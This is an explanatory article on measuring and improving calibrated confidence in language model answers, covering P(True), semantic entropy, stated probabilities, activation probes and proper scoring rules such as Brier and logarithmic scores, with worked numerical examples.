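# Calibrated confidence in language model answers: how likely a claim is, and how likely it is to change

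## What it means for an answer to be calibrated

A forecaster is calibrated when their confidence matches how often they are right. For example, of a hundred statements to which they give an 80% chance, about 80 should be true. Statisticians developed much of this idea on weather forecasts, and researchers now apply it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Because these models can sound sure when they are wrong, a reader has good reason to want a probability next to the answer. The reader may also want to know whether an answer that is true today will still be true next year, which even a well-calibrated probability that it is true today does not measure.

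### Three claims, three questions

A claim here is a single statement that somebody could judge true or false, with its date and scope fixed. The examples throughout are "Canberra is the capital of Australia", "N is the UK prime minister" and "GLP-1 drugs reduce heavy drinking". For each, a reader can ask whether it is true, how sure to be, and how likely the answer is to change.

Canberra is Australia's capital, one should be close to certain of that, and nobody expects Australia to move its capital, so distinguishing the three questions makes little difference here.

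The claim "Andy Burnham is the UK prime minister" is different because it is a mutable fact, one that changes when the world does. Burnham replaced Keir Starmer on 20 July 2026, and WXXI News' *Andy Burnham becomes U.K. prime minister* (2026) counts him as the seventh holder of the office in a decade. *UK Politics Explained, Who Holds Power in 2026* (Petrov, 2026) still listed him as prime minister on 24 October. The claim therefore deserved nearly full confidence on that day, but it is sure to become false at some point, possibly at short notice, since a British governing party can replace its leader, and with the leader the prime minister, without a general election. Adding the date removes the problem, because "Andy Burnham was prime minister on 24 October 2026" will never need revising.

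Confidence in the third claim can change even if the world stays the same. GLP-1 drugs, such as semaglutide, treat diabetes and obesity, and doctors became interested in using them for alcohol problems after patients reported losing much of their interest in drinking. The editorial *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking* reports that a first randomized trial, of the drug exenatide, missed its main drinking outcome, while later semaglutide trials mostly found improvements. HealthDay's *Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists May Be Treatment for Alcohol Use Disorder* (2026) summarises one of those later trials, in which 108 people with both alcohol use disorder and obesity took either semaglutide or a placebo. Heavy drinking days fell by 41.1 percentage points on the drug and by 26.4 points on the placebo. A careful reader might put the general claim at, say, 0.8, knowing that one large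 trial could raise it to 0.95 or lower it to 0.5. Two claims at 0.8 can differ greatly in their resilience, which is how firmly the confidence holds up against new evidence.

Confidence is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a model attaches to a claim being true. A verdict is an answer with no degree of confidence attached, such as "true" or "refuted". Abstention means declining to give a verdict, for example by writing "I don't know". A system that returns only the verdict "true" for both the Canberra claim and the GLP-1 claim omits most of the information the reader needed.

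### Calibrated and useless

In a town where it rains on one day in five, a forecaster could look up that yearly average and announce a 20% chance of rain every evening. The forecaster would be calibrated, because it would rain on about 20 of every 100 days. But the forecast would be the same every day, so it wouldn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella tomorrow.

*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) gives a starker example, in which it rains every second day. A forecaster who ignores this pattern and always says 50% passes the calibration test, and so does one with a crystal ball who says 0% or 100% and is never wrong.

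The first forecaster lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence separates true claims from false ones. We can picture it as how often a randomly drawn true claim has higher confidence than a randomly drawn false one. If a forecaster gives every claim the same number, every comparison is a tie, which is no better than tossing a coin. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) similarly notes that a language model would be perfectly calibrated if it attached its overall accuracy to every answer, but its confidence would then give no information about any particular answer.

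A model can also discriminate perfectly between true and false claims and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose it gives 0.6 to every true claim and 0.4 to every false one. The claims at 0.6 are then true every time, rather than 60% of the time. This fault is much easier to repair, since anyone who notices the pattern can read 0.6 as "true" and 0.4 as "false". Relabelling can't help the forecaster who always says 20%, because true and false claims get the same number.

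The difference shows up in what people can do with a forecast. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, sets up a small decision problem in which carrying an umbrella on a dry day costs 1 and getting caught in the rain without one costs 3. It then pays to carry the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 25%. Apply those costs to 100 days in the town above, 20 of them wet:

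- With "20%" every day, people never carry an umbrella. They get wet 20 times, at a total cost of 60.
- A better forecaster says 60% on 20 of the days, of which 12 turn out wet, and 10% on the other 80, of which 8 turn out wet. People carry umbrellas on the 60% days, for nothing on 8 of them, and get caught on 8 of the others. The total cost is 32.
- With a crystal ball the cost is zero.

All three forecasters are calibrated, but researchers disagree about how much calibration is worth by itself. Höltgen reports that Perdomo and Recht (2025) think it is useful mostly for communication, because people share an understanding of what "70%" means. He replies that when two forecasters discriminate equally well, the calibrated one guarantees better decisions, and that calibrated forecasts let people work out in advance how well a policy will serve them overall. The umbrella rule partly supports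 him, because the 25% threshold is right only if it rains on a quarter of the days with a 25% forecast.

Calibration also depends on which questions the forecaster is asked. Imagine a model that gives 80% to all its answers about capital cities and about drug trials, in equal numbers, and gets 95% of the capitals right but only 65% of the trials. Its answers are calibrated overall, but the model is overconfident for a doctor who asks only about drug trials. Matta and colleagues illustrate this with the subset of questions that a model answers wrongly, on which any confidence above zero is too high. Dawid's rules would forbid this test, because he requires whoever picks the subset to do so without looking at the outcomes. His rules do allow splitting the questions by topic or difficulty, which often reveals miscalibration.

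### Why one answer cannot test a 70%

In May 2011, days after American troops killed Osama bin Laden, President Obama told an interviewer that beforehand it had been "a 55/45 situation" whether bin Laden was in the building. (Dawid uses this as one of his examples.) Bin Laden was there, but that doesn't show whether 55% was too low, because events with a 55% chance and events with a 90% chance both happen more often than not.

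When a model gives 70% to a claim, whether the claim turns out to be true is only weak evidence about whether 70% was the right confidence, since about three in ten such claims should be false even if the model is calibrated. A single outcome is stronger evidence when the confidence is close to 0 or 1, which is the exception that Höltgen allows. If a model gives 99.9% to a claim that turns out to be false, very bad luck is possible, but it is far more plausible that the confidence was too high. In the middle of the range, one has to collect many answers and count how many are true.

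Höltgen derives a rough guide to how many predictions need to be checked. If a forecaster's probabilities are 20 points too high on average over a large collection of predictions, the chance that the error looks smaller than 5 points is at most about one in ten in a random sample of 200, and about one in 250 in a sample of 500. A few dozen answers can therefore make a badly calibrated model look fine, and splitting them by topic leaves even fewer to check in each.

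A probability describes the state of somebody's information, so it can apply even to a settled fact like the capital of Australia. Dawid makes explicit that forecasts are relative to an information base, and that a forecaster with more information will usually give different numbers from one with less, though both can be calibrated. Similarly, one model could give the GLP-1 claim a probability of 0.6 and another, better informed because it has access to newer trials, could give it 0.9, and both could be calibrated over all their answers. There is therefore no "true" confidence for a single claim against which to judge either model.

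### From the next word to the truth of a claim

A language model computes probabilities as it writes an answer, but that alone does not make the answer calibrated. The model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text "The capital of Australia is", it computes a probability for each of the many tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary being the next one. Software uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the model splits "Canberra" into two tokens, and gives 0.9 to the first and 0.99 to the second once the first is in place, the whole word gets a probability of about 0.89.

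Developers build these models in two main stages. They first train a base model, which learns only to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. The training penalises the model for giving a low probability to the token that came next, and over many examples the penalty is smallest when the probabilities match the frequencies. If a phrase continues in a certain way in 70% of cases, the model minimises its penalty by giving that continuation a probability of 0.7. Training therefore pushes a base model towards calibration about which text comes next.

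Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions and answers questions. Developers show it examples of good answers and reward it for answers that people or automatic graders prefer. These preferences don't require the model's probabilities to match any frequency. Matta and colleagues cite OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, a 2023 model, for the finding that calibration got worse during post-training.

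Even a base model's probabilities are probabilities of strings of words, and one claim has many wordings. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, pointed out that wordings with the same meaning, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for a fixed supply of probability. Suppose a model, asked for the capital of Australia, gives these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

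| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Sydney" | 0.25 |
| "It's Canberra" | 0.25 |
| "Canberra" | 0.20 |
| "The capital of Australia is Canberra" | 0.20 |
| anything else | 0.10 |

The strings that mean Canberra have a total probability of 0.65, but a program that compares only the two strings "Canberra" and "Sydney" will pick Sydney. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that this can't happen if the probability on strings outside the answer choices is smaller than the gap between the top two choices. In the table, the outside strings hold 0.55 and the gap is only 0.05, so that guarantee doesn't apply.

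Adding up the wordings helps, but the 0.65 is still only the probability that the model will produce the answer Canberra. Matta and colleagues separate this from the model's confidence that Canberra is correct, because answers vary between runs due to the way the software draws tokens, which need not reflect any doubt about the world. If most of the training text on some subject repeated the same mistake, a model could produce that mistake nearly every time. Treating the probability of an answer as the model's confidence in it requires an assumption, which they say researchers usually make without stating it.

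When a model is asked how sure it is, its reply is also generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a model has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do. It adds that a model does not abstain by default, because it was trained to continue text. Both points seem right about base models, but they apply less to models trained to report their confidence or to say "I don't know". How well such training works is an empirical question.

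### Where the uncertainty comes from

A confidence of 0.5 can have several causes, and nobody can tell from the number which of them is at work.

The model may lack the knowledge. For example, the 1954 population of a small Australian town is recorded somewhere, but the model may have seen the figure only once in training, or never. More training data would help, and so would letting the model look the figure up.

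The question may also be ambiguous. "Do GLP-1 drugs reduce drinking?" doesn't specify the drug, the patients or the measure of drinking, and the answer depends on all three. The systematic review *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists and Alcohol Use Outcomes* describes a semaglutide trial in which people on the drug had fewer drinks per drinking day than people on placebo, but drinks per calendar day did not differ significantly. A model might have accurate information about this trial and still be uncertain whether to answer yes or no. It would do better to ask what the user means or to answer each version separately. This ambiguity is why the definition of a claim requires a fixed scope.

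Finally, it may be that nobody knows the answer. *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking* lists among the unsettled questions whether any benefit comes from the drugs' effect on reward in the brain, from weight loss, from feeling unwell during treatment, or from some mixture of these. A model that had read every trial published so far should still be unsure. Looking things up or rephrasing the question won't resolve this uncertainty, because the studies that could do so haven't been run.

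## Getting a probability for a claim out of a model

A model will give a probability for almost any sentence, including sentences that nobody could judge true or false. So before asking for one, someone has to write the claim as a single proposition, with a date and a rule for deciding whether it is true.

### Fixing the claim

"GLP-1 drugs reduce heavy drinking" has no date and no rule, and it leaves open which drug it means, who takes it and what the drug has to beat. One possible rewrite is:

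> In randomized trials published by 24 October 2026, adults with alcohol use disorder had fewer heavy drinking days on semaglutide than on a placebo.

The rule could be that the claim is true if a meta-analysis of all those trials finds a difference in that direction, with a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero. A heavy drinking day could mean at least five drinks for a man or four for a woman, a common American definition. Someone else might require two separate trials that each find a significant difference, and the same claim might be false under that rule. Either rule works if people choose it before they look at the answer.

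Splitting a compound claim into its parts matters as much as dating it. "Semaglutide reduces heavy drinking by acting on reward in the brain" contains one claim about an effect and another about its cause. A model could reasonably give the whole sentence 0.3 and the effect alone 0.9, and a reader who sees only the 0.3 will think the drug probably doesn't work. The Canberra claim can be used as it is, and the prime minister claim needs only a name and a date.

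Methods that start from a question instead of a claim should use questions with one right answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, give an example from the researcher Owain Evans in which a model must name a composite number between 1 and 100. Picking numbers at random succeeds about three times in four, so a 75% success rate wouldn't show that the model knows what a composite number is.

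### Reading the probability of "true"

The most direct method presents the claim and asks for a one-letter judgement:

> Claim: Canberra is the capital of Australia.
> Is the claim (A) true or (B) false?

Software then reads the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. If "A" gets 0.72, "B" gets 0.18 and the rest goes to other tokens, the confidence in "A" is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18) = 0.8. Because the answer is a single letter, probability is no longer split between phrasings such as "Canberra" and "It's Canberra".

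Kadavath and colleagues, a team at Anthropic, called this number P(True). They tested it mainly on base models, the largest with 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). When the proposed answers came from existing multiple-choice tests, the largest model was well calibrated, except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. It did worse on its own answers. With no solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually near 50%. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers are harder to judge because they lie close to its boundary between plausible and implausible. This makes sense, since a model rarely produces an answer it finds implausible.

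Adding up to 20 solved examples to the prompt improved calibration more than discrimination. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers to the question before asking about one of them improved its judgement of short answers, but helped less with computer code and worked maths solutions.

The same team also trained models to predict P(IK), for "I know", the probability that the model will answer a given question correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". The trained model was very well calibrated on new trivia questions, but its calibration didn't carry over well to other tasks. On a story-completion task its Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, was 0.431. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gets 0.25.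 P(IK) is also estimated for a question rather than for a particular answer, so a high value for "What is the capital of Australia?" doesn't show whether "Sydney is the capital" is true. It is more useful for deciding whether to consult the model on a subject at all.

P(True) has a bigger problem with the post-trained models that people use as assistants. In a quick test on one such model, Kadavath and colleagues found the probabilities far too extreme, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed them. Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities. At 2.5, odds of 99 to 1 shrink to about 6 to 1, so 0.99 becomes 0.86.

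In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured how post-training affects the calibration of P(True) in six newer models whose weights anyone can download. They asked each model about all four options, in turn, for questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They report expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. ECE was higher after post-training for all six models, rising from 0.027 to 0.113 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.043 to 0.318 for Gemma 3 27B.

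P(True) takes one short call, but the provider has to reveal token probabilities. If it doesn't, one can ask the true-or-false question ten times and use the fraction of "true" answers, which is a coarser estimate.

### Sampling the answer many times

If a model answers a question differently each time, it probably doesn't know the answer. Suppose somebody asks a model ten times which drug the first randomized trial of a GLP-1 drug for alcohol use disorder tested, and gets these replies (invented for the example):

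| Meaning | Wordings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exenatide | "Exenatide" (3), "It was exenatide" (2), "The trial tested exenatide" (1) | 0.6 |
| Semaglutide | "Semaglutide" (2), "It was semaglutide" (1) | 0.3 |
| Liraglutide | "Liraglutide" (1) | 0.1 |

The agreement on exenatide is 0.6, and one can use that directly as the confidence in "the trial tested exenatide". Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compute a different number from the same shares, which measures how scattered the meanings are:

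SE = −Σ p ln p = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90

Semantic entropy is 0 when all ten answers mean the same thing and about 2.30 when all ten differ in meaning. Treating the six wordings in the table as six different answers would give 1.70, so the model would look much less certain than it is.

Farquhar and colleagues group the answers by having a language model judge whether one answer implies another in the context of the question. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other. The software compares each new answer with one member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches. The full version of the method weights each group by the token probabilities of its answers. A simpler version counts the answers in each group, as in the table. It needs only the text of the answers, and it worked about as well.

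Agreement, the share of answers that name the same thing, is easy to confuse with entropy, which measures how spread out all the answers to a question are. If six answers name exenatide and four name semaglutide, agreement on exenatide is 0.6 and the entropy is 0.67. If the other four each name a different drug, agreement is still 0.6 but the entropy rises to 1.23. Entropy isn't a probability, so the share is normally the better starting point for estimating how likely a claim is.

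The claim may also be fixed in advance, and then the answers don't need to be grouped with each other. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes taking 25 fresh answers to the prompt and classing each one as implying the claim, contradicting it or neither. Its score is the entropy over those three classes, so 25 contradictions score zero, just as 25 confirmations do. The share of answers that imply the claim distinguishes these two cases. With 15 confirmations, 5 contradictions and 5 answers that do neither, one could leave out the last 5 and report 15 out of 20, or 0.75.

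Farquhar and colleagues compared semantic entropy with other methods over 30 combinations of models and question sets. They measured discrimination by AUROC, the chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than an incorrect one (0.5 is random guessing, 1 is perfect). Semantic entropy scored 0.790, P(True) 0.698, and entropy computed over exact wordings 0.691. The models are now old (Llama 2, Falcon and an early Mistral), and P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so it may trail semantic entropy by less today.

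Sampling can only detect errors that vary between samples. A misconception that the model repeats ten times out of ten has an agreement of 1 and an entropy of 0, and Farquhar and colleagues state that their method doesn't address this. Sampling can also miss outdated facts. If a model's training data ends in June 2026 and it is asked in October who the prime minister is, it could answer "Keir Starmer" every time, even if he had been replaced since June.

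The grouping can also go wrong. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, some answers gave 1998 as the launch date of a television service and others gave 1 October 1998. The software put them in separate groups, so the model appeared uncertain even though the answers agreed on the year. Whether a year and a full date count as the same answer depends on the question, so the rule for deciding the claim should specify this.

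Ten samples also give only a rough estimate. If a model would name exenatide 60% of the time in the long run, the share of ten answers that name it will typically be off by about 15 percentage points by chance. With 25 answers, the typical error is about 10 points.

The main practical objection is the amount of computation, since every claim needs ten answers and many comparisons. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) proposes a Bayesian way to estimate semantic entropy with less computation. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) avoids resampling by combining the average and peak uncertainty over the tokens of a single answer. On eight question sets and ten models, its detection performance was statistically indistinguishable from methods that sample repeatedly. This is encouraging, but the method needs token probabilities, and it scores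 an answer the model has just written, which isn't quite the same as scoring a claim from elsewhere.

### Asking for a number

One way to get a probability for a claim is to ask the model for it, but the replies tend to be high and round. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) found in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* that the stated numbers mostly fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports that five newer models mostly gave values above 0.90 on 10,000 reasoning problems, although the models' accuracy differed a lot. Such numbers are too high on average and do little to distinguish true claims from false ones.

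Asking for alternatives helps with the first half of this problem, that the stated probabilities are too high. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, had models give several guesses with a probability for each, and took the most probable guess as the answer. The idea comes from the finding in psychology that considering other answers makes people less overconfident. On science exam questions, asking for four guesses instead of one reduced GPT-3.5's calibration error from 0.234 to 0.065 and GPT-4's from 0.201 to 0.056. Having the model reason step by step before stating its confidence did not improve calibration.

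The extra guesses did little for discrimination, though. Tian and colleagues also measured how accurate the remaining answers are as one discards the least confident, and for GPT-3.5 this score rose only from 0.744 with one guess to 0.763 with four. They could also have got most of the improvement by rescaling, since fitting a single correction to the one-guess numbers cut the error from 0.234 to 0.084 without changing the prompt. So someone who has a set of questions with known answers can correct much of the overconfidence afterwards, and the several-guesses prompt is most useful to someone who doesn't.

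For a claim that is simply true or false, the nearest equivalent is to list the possible outcomes and ask for the probability of each. For semaglutide, one could ask how likely the pooled trials are to show fewer heavy drinking days, more of them, or no clear difference, and require the three probabilities to add up to 100%. This extends the method Tian and colleagues tested on short-answer questions. Requiring the total is important because when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models about the four options of a multiple-choice question separately, the average total was always above 100%, and in one condition it was about 315%.

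Xiong and colleagues also combine stated confidence with sampling. They add up the stated confidences of the samples that give a certain answer, and divide by the total for all samples. Suppose the six exenatide answers in the earlier example came with 90% each, the three semaglutide answers with 80% each, and the liraglutide answer with 60%. Exenatide then gets 540 / 840, or 0.64, where plain counting gave 0.60. The difference is small because the stated confidences are similar. They also describe varying the samples by adding a misleading hint ("I think the answer might be...") and checking whether the answer changes.

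"Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?" compares methods that need only text with methods that use token probabilities. The text-only methods had an AUROC of 0.522 and the others 0.605, a gap the paper calls narrow. The gap is narrow partly because neither kind of method did well, with 0.522 barely better than chance.

#### Do stated numbers beat token probabilities?

Tian and colleagues concluded that, for post-trained models, stated confidence is usually better calibrated than the model's probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. In all six of their post-trained models, P(True) had a lower ECE than a stated percentage. For example, Llama 3.1 70B had an ECE of 0.113 with P(True) and 0.414 with a stated percentage.

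The studies differ in the claims they tested as well as the models. Tian and colleagues scored only the model's top answer, which is often right, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues scored all four options, three of which are wrong. A model that gives every claim a 90% probability appears fairly well calibrated if 85% of the claims are true, but badly calibrated if only 25% are. Someone checking claims from the internet, many of which are false, is closer to the second situation and should be wary of stated percentages that researchers have tested only on a model's top answers.

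### Who wrote the answer?

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' main finding is that a model is more confident in an answer when it appears as the model's own. Chat software marks which text came from the user and which from the assistant. The researchers placed a possible answer to a question in either the assistant's text or the user's, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. On MMLU, averaged over the six models, confidence was higher for answers in the assistant's text by 16 points when they read it from P(True), 18 points when they asked for a percentage, and 27 points when they asked for a phrase such as "somewhat high".

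Moving the answer into the user's text therefore improved calibration, reducing ECE by an average of 0.098 for P(True), 0.179 for percentages and 0.261 for phrases. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report an improvement of "up to 26%", which matches the average for phrases, so it means an absolute drop of 26 percentage points in ECE rather than a relative drop of 26%. The effect varied widely between models. With percentages, the reduction was 0.347 for Qwen3 30B but only 0.020 for Llama 3.1 70B, which was not statistically significant. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed reductions between 0.077 and 0.113.

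Part of this gain comes from the design. Three of the four options are false and the models were overconfident about most of them, so almost anything that lowers confidence overall would also lower the error. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues saw no clear separation between correct and incorrect answers in a plot of individual answers. The gap persisted on questions without a list of options, though it was mostly smaller. It seems safe to conclude that the reframing removes some overconfidence, but there is less reason to expect it to distinguish true claims from false ones.

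Confidence in the user's version was lower, although a tendency to agree with users would have raised it. This is perhaps because the prompt presented the answer neutrally, without the user vouching for it. In practice, this means opening a new session and pasting in the claim as text to be judged, without adding "I think".

### Reading the activations

While a model processes text, each of its layers computes thousands of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results to predict something, such as whether the model's answer will be right. Researchers fit the weights on questions with known answers. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and moving the activations in that direction raises the prediction.

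In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) fitted one probe to predict how often a model answers a question correctly in 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it states. On new questions, using the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe explained 55% of the variation in accuracy and the second explained 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

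Miao and Ungar then compared the two directions by their cosine, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine stayed below 0.04 in every layer. This is about what one would expect if the directions were unrelated, since two random directions in such a large space are also nearly at right angles. Because a single pair of directions can miss an overlap, they also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity, which were almost as far apart as random sets. They conclude that the model has information about its accuracy that isn't reflected in the confidence it states, and call this the confidence-faithfulness gap.

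The accuracy and confidence directions were less cleanly separated when each was found by another method, subtracting the average activations for low values from the average for high ones. When the model only had to rate its confidence, the cosine between them rose to 0.26. When it also had to solve the problem, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, meaning that activations associated with high stated confidence were associated with low accuracy. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination", but their combined prompt asks for the rating before the solution, so reasoning that the model has already written can hardly be the cause. Even so, the result is another reason to ask for confidence separately.

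To close the gap, Miao and Ungar use the accuracy probe to set a target for each question. They then add a multiple of the confidence direction to the activations, a method called steering, choosing the amount that should bring the stated number to the target. On a set of mathematics problems, steering lowered ECE from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral 7B, and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen2.5-7B. They describe this as a four- to sevenfold improvement, but the figures show improvements ranging from 3.4-fold to 10.6-fold.

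These gains are large, but their practical value has some limits. All the models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and each steered figure is an average over 50 generated ratings. The comparison also omits the obvious alternative of showing the user the probe's own estimate without steering. Like P(IK), the probe predicts whether the model will answer a question correctly, so it would need different training data to estimate whether someone else's claim is true.

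Probes tend to fail on unfamiliar material. A similar classifier in Farquhar and colleagues' comparison got worse when its training questions came from a different collection than the test questions. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) instead trains probes to predict semantic entropy from the activations, which removes the need to resample answers to each new question. Semantic entropy misses errors that the model makes every time, and a probe trained to predict it should miss them too.

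### Training the result of sampling into the stated number

Asking a model how confident it is takes much less compute than sampling, but the answer is often uninformative. One possible solution is to train the model to state what sampling would have shown. Cacioli (2026) tried this with Gemma 3 4B, a small post-trained model, in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*. He pre-registered the study, which means he published his plan before collecting the data, including the result that would make him stop.

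Before training, the model gave near-maximum confidence to 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions and got 57.2% of them right. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.554. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 other questions and set a target confidence for each question based on how many were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. He then trained the model to give its most frequent answer followed by the target confidence. He planned to keep only the questions whose most frequent answer was right, to avoid teaching the model falsehoods.

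That filter ruined the experiment because it removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with low targets. Training on the rest taught the model to output 95% for every question. AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy fell by 7.6 points, which under the plan meant stopping.

Cacioli then ran an unplanned version with all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.774, better than the 0.701 he got from the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled targets stayed at 0.501, so the improvement came from the targets. But the new model almost always gave either 5% or 95%, and these values were about 17 or 18 points too extreme. Of the answers given 95%, 77.1% were right, and of those given 5%, 22.3% were. Accuracy also still dropped by 7.5 points. Cacioli used one small model and one training run, and he presents the result as exploratory.

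The word "self-consistency" in the title can also mislead, because the targets count samples that were correct according to an answer key, and a model can agree with itself perfectly and still be wrong. The AUROC of 0.999 that Cacioli gives for ten-sample self-consistency uses the answer key too, so readers shouldn't expect agreement alone to match it. Using the key did allow the training to assign 5% to a mistake that the model makes every time, which agreement would have scored as certain. Training methods that reward a model for honest confidence go further in this direction.

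### Which method to use

The choice depends mostly on what the provider reveals.

| Access | Method | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Stated probabilities for all the competing possibilities, in a new session | One short call |
| Text only, larger budget | Ten or more sampled answers, sorted by whether they imply the claim | Ten answers plus the comparisons |
| Token probabilities | P(True), with solved examples in the prompt | One call that generates one token |
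| Model weights and labelled questions | Linear probe | Very little after training |

If token probabilities are available, P(True) is a sensible default for a claim that is either true or false, because it takes little compute and applies to the claim directly. Sampling is worth the extra compute for names, dates and other specific details that a model might make up, since those errors vary from one answer to the next. A probe is worth training for someone who has to check thousands of similar claims and already knows whether many of them are true.

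Letting the model look the answer up is more useful than drawing ten more samples when the claim involves a widespread misconception, or an office whose holder may have changed since training. With any of these methods, it also helps to set aside a few hundred claims of the same kind with known answers. These can be used to measure how far off the probabilities are, and a single correction fitted to them often removes much of the error.

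## Scoring probabilities against what turned out true

Several methods can score a model's confidence in a set of claims once we know which claims are true, and these methods can rank two forecasters differently. To compare the methods, suppose a model gives ten answers a confidence of 0.9 and gets 7 right, and gives another ten a confidence of 0.6 and gets 6 right.

### Calibration and discrimination measures

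A reliability diagram plots confidence along the bottom and the share of right answers up the side, so a calibrated forecaster's points fall on the diagonal. The model's answers at 0.6 fall on it. Those at 0.9 were right 70% of the time, so their point lies well below the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence. According to *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2023), weather forecasters were already tabulating rain forecasts this way in 1920. The diagram shows which confidence levels are miscalibrated, but unless it also gives the number of answers at each level, a point based on three answers looks the same as one based on three thousand.

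Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. With the answers sorted into bins by confidence, the formula is:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|
= 0.5 × |0.7 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.10

This hides the direction of the error, so Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, also report a signed figure:

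overconfidence = average confidence − accuracy = 0.75 − 0.65 = +0.10

The signed figure has the opposite weakness. It is zero for a model whose confidence is 20 points too high on half its answers and 20 points too low on the rest.

AUROC, the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, measures only discrimination. A tie counts as half. Here 13 right and 7 wrong answers make 91 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 28 of them and 45 are ties:

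AUROC = (28 + 0.5 × 45) / 91 ≈ 0.555

That is barely better than a coin toss. AUROC doesn't measure calibration, because it would be the same if the model divided all its confidences by ten.

A forecaster who gives 0.65 to all twenty answers has an ECE of 0, because 13 of the 20 are right. This forecaster beats the model on ECE despite having no discrimination. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that the problem is worse on easy question sets, where uniformly high confidence gets a deceptively low ECE.

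### Scores that reward honesty

The Brier score compares each confidence p with the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

A right answer given at 0.9 has a squared error of 0.01, and a wrong one has a squared error of 0.81. At 0.6, the squared errors are 0.16 and 0.36. The squared errors for the twenty answers add up to 4.9, which gives an average, or Brier score, of 0.245. Lower is better, so the forecaster who always says 0.65 does better, with a score of 0.2275.

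Suppose a forecaster believes that a claim has probability p but states q. The score they should expect is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only when q = p. So the forecaster does best by stating what they believe, which makes the Brier score a strictly proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines these rules in general as those that give an honest forecast a better expected score than any other forecast.

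Squaring the difference is essential because the plain absolute difference |p − y| is not proper, which students are asked to show in an exercise in the teaching note *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026). Someone who believes 0.7 and reports it has an expected absolute error of 0.42, but reporting 1 would lower it to 0.30. ECE isn't proper either, since forecasters who know their overall accuracy can get an ECE close to zero by reporting that accuracy as their confidence every time.

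The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It depends on the probability the forecaster gave to what turned out to be the case:

log score = −ln p if the claim is true, −ln(1 − p) if it is false

The two scores differ most near certainty. Raising the confidence in a false claim from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only 0.02 to the Brier penalty, but it raises the logarithmic penalty from 4.6 to 6.9. At a confidence of 1.0, the logarithmic penalty is infinite, and one such error makes the average infinite too. A model that often writes "100%" therefore needs a cap, say at 0.99, and the choice of cap can affect the result. Among forecasting tournaments, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025).

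| | The model | Always 0.65 | Always 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.10 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Signed overconfidence | +0.10 | 0 | −0.15 |
| Brier score | 0.245 | 0.2275 | 0.25 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.719 | 0.647 | 0.693 |
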